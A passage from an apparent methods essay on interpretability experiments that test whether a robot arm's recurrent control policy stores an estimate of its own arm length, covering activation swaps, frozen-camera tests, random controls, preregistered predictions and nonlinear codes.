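Here $y_{\text{normal}}$ and $y_{\text{swap}}$ are the hand's final distances without and with the swap, and $L_{\text{donor}}$ is the length of the arm the activations came from. $E$ is 1 if the swap causes the full predicted error and 0 if it causes none. If the hand stops at 0.50 m normally and at 0.43 m after the swap, $E$ is 0.84. The same score works for pushes, using the change in force and its predicted value.

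A search trained on swaps might also find a direction near the output that reduces the torque, which would make the hand stop short without changing any estimate of length. The experimenter should therefore train the search only on reaches to some of the targets, then test it on other targets and on pushes. If the direction changes the length estimate, pushes should become too strong when reaches become too short, whereas a direction that weakened every movement would make pushes weaker too.

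### Feedback and joint dynamics

The next tests would freeze, delay or remove the camera reading. A network that has always had a working camera has never received a frozen reading, so strange behaviour might come from the unfamiliar input rather than a missing internal estimate. Pan and colleagues tried a less disruptive substitute on their stair-climbing humanoid. For one second, or 50 control steps, they fed the policy observations predicted by the reconstruction network used in training. In these predictions, the robot kept moving forward with alternating legs during steady climbing, but its posture became badly unstable just after its foot first struck a stair.

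Predicted camera readings for the arm would change more naturally than frozen ones. But the network predicting them might contain the arm's length, so success wouldn't establish that the policy had stored it. If the policy passes with both frozen and predicted readings, that objection is much weaker.

The pause at 0° is also useful for dynamical analysis, because every arm then produces the same inputs. The hidden states for different arms should stay apart if the network stores the length, but converge as traces of the practice reaches fade if it relies on feedback alone. A search for fixed points under these constant inputs could show whether the fixed points lie along a line ordered by length.

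Lengthening the pause to ten seconds would test how well the arm-length estimate persists. If it gradually drifts towards the training average of 1.0 m, then with the camera off, a 1.2 m arm should increasingly overshoot the 0.5 m target, towards 0.6 m, while a 0.8 m arm should fall short, towards 0.4 m. Random forgetting wouldn't produce opposite errors in long and short arms.

### Random controls and fixed predictions

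In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis, a standard one at the time, made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the case to argue for testing interpretability methods on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism. In the paper's example, a probe on an untrained language model predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance.

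The arm test would carry the same risk. Searching five layers at 20 moments means running 100 tests, and about five would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The experimenter should choose the layer and moment on one set of episodes and test them on another. They should also run the whole search on untrained networks.

Each swap would need to be compared with random changes of the same size. The experimenter could change the hidden state in 100 random directions and measure $E$ each time. A candidate no better than a random direction would beat all 100 only about once in 101 tries. Swaps between arms of the same length would check whether copying activations is itself disruptive. Paired runs should share the same network, target and starting state, much as Jhunjhunwala and colleagues matched their freezing and lesion runs by seed, training cycle and change of task.

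It also helps to measure the effect before feedback can hide it. Guan and colleagues did this for their substitutions at recorded moments by measuring the largest change in any component of the action. For the arm, the equivalent is the change in the first torque command after the pause.

Researchers should fix their predictions before anyone examines the held-out data. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, did this with dated records in a code repository. For each model, the team recorded how they would split the data, which layers they would test, how they would compute the direction, and a numerical pass mark for each of six predictions. They then tested each prediction once on the held-out data and reported the failures.

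For the arm, the record might require $E$ to lie between 0.8 and 1.2 on held-out lengths, for both reaches and pushes, in at least eight of the ten networks. It might also require the average for random directions and same-length swaps to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. These thresholds are judgement calls, but choosing them after seeing the results would make it too easy to call a weak result a success.

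### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows the expected results if one hypothesis is entirely right. Testing the fourth hypothesis requires an extra group of networks that send hand positions or displacements to lower-level software containing the arm's length.

| Test | Stored and used parameter | Distributed action-specific code | Feedback without storage | Model in other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
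| Probe after the pause | Predicts held-out lengths | May predict them, but from different activations for each action | No better than the controls | No better than the controls |
| Swap between arms | Predicted error in all reaches and pushes | Predicted error only in the actions used to find the code | No predicted error | No predicted error until someone changes the length in the software |
| View of the hand frozen, target moved | Reaches the target | Reaches it only if practised | Keeps turning | Reaches it if the policy sends positions, but keeps moving if it sends displacements |
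| New arm, one practice reach, then a different target without the camera | Reaches the target | Misses | Cannot correct its course | Misses until someone updates the software |
| Hidden states during the pause | Stay in order of length | Differ between arms, with no single variable that serves every action | Converge | Converge |

The swap and the single practice reach best distinguish the first two hypotheses. A long pause may erase either kind of code, so convergence after the pause doesn't alone show that the network never stored anything. The experimenter should therefore check whether the states had already converged when the practice ended.

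### Mixed results

A trained network may well combine M and F, using a rough estimate for the first movement and the camera for the rest. Swapping an estimate of 1.2 into the network while it controls a 1.0 m arm would then send the hand towards 0.417 m, after which the camera would guide it to 0.5 m. An experimenter who recorded only the final position would find no effect. Experimenters should therefore try the swap with the camera both on and off, and measure the start of the movement separately.

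A network could instead recompute the length at every step from the joint angle and the hand's position. It would make the predicted error if the experimenter held the swapped value in place, but it would fail with a frozen camera. Suppose the camera's reading freezes at 0.5 m on the 1.2 m arm and the target moves to 0.6 m. The network first aims for 30°, which is correct. At 30°, the frozen reading implies a length of 1.0 m, so the network aims for 36.9°, and then for 46.1°. This network uses an estimate of its body without storing it. Bechtel would probably count that estimate as a representation, while Clark and Grush would want it to persist without the sensors.

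Redundancy can weaken the effect of a swap. If a network averages two copies of its estimate and the experimenter changes only one from 1.0 to 1.2, the hand stops at 0.455 m and $E$ is about 0.55. A network that relies only partly on its estimate could produce the same score. Swapping several candidate groups together would help distinguish the two cases.

Lesions have a similar problem, because other pathways can compensate for the missing one. In the VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task combinations, which they interpret as redundancy. A lesion that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

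The variable may also represent the arm's apparent length rather than its real length. M estimates length from the hand's apparent distance, so a camera that magnifies everything by 20 per cent makes a 1.0 m arm look 1.2 m long. If the target's distance comes from the same camera, the two errors cancel and M still reaches the target, but it pushes 20 per cent too hard. The experimenter could find out which length the network tracks by varying the magnification and the arm's real length separately.

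### Nonlinear codes and failed searches

A linear search can miss an estimate that the network uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. Networks with 64 hidden units repeated 97 per cent of the sequences perfectly, so they had evidently stored the symbols. Yet swaps based on a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, and those based on pairs of symbols worked only 1 per cent of the time.

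The search method succeeded on a control network of similar size, so it probably did not cause the failure. The team then noticed that the networks' gates, which control how much new input enters the memory, closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that each symbol's position was stored in the magnitude of its pattern. Swaps based on that idea worked 87 per cent of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the original linear swaps worked almost every time.

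An arm controller might similarly hold a pattern for the target in its hidden state, with the whole pattern multiplied by the arm's length. No single direction would then carry the length, but scaling the pattern would change the encoded length. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a nonlinear form. This finding is less reassuring for robots, because many walking policies are small recurrent networks.

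Allowing any nonlinear transformation doesn't solve the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. In one of their experiments, swaps in untrained language models produced the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time, because the transformation was powerful enough to supply the algorithm itself.

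The proof doesn't guarantee that such a match will work on new data, so it is still useful to test on held-out lengths and actions. The experimenter should start with linear codes and then try specific nonlinear ones, such as scaling. Any method that finds a usable length in the untrained or memoryless networks is too flexible.

If the search finds nothing in the main group, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search succeeds in the ten networks that received the true length. Nine successes would make the failure fairly good evidence against a similar code in the main group, though not against a different kind of code, while only two would make it very weak evidence.

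Walking robots offer a more realistic check. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* compares three policies. The first receives estimates of trunk mass and joint limits in physical units, the second receives a learned code, and the third acts directly on its history. The physical estimates approach the true values within 0.4 seconds of a change. Adding 5 kg to the mass estimate for an unloaded robot should make it walk as it did under a real 5 kg load. An experimenter could then check whether the search finds the mass in the activations of the first two policies before trying it on the third. The third policy walked less well, so even a careful search that found no estimate there might only show that this policy had learned too little about its body.
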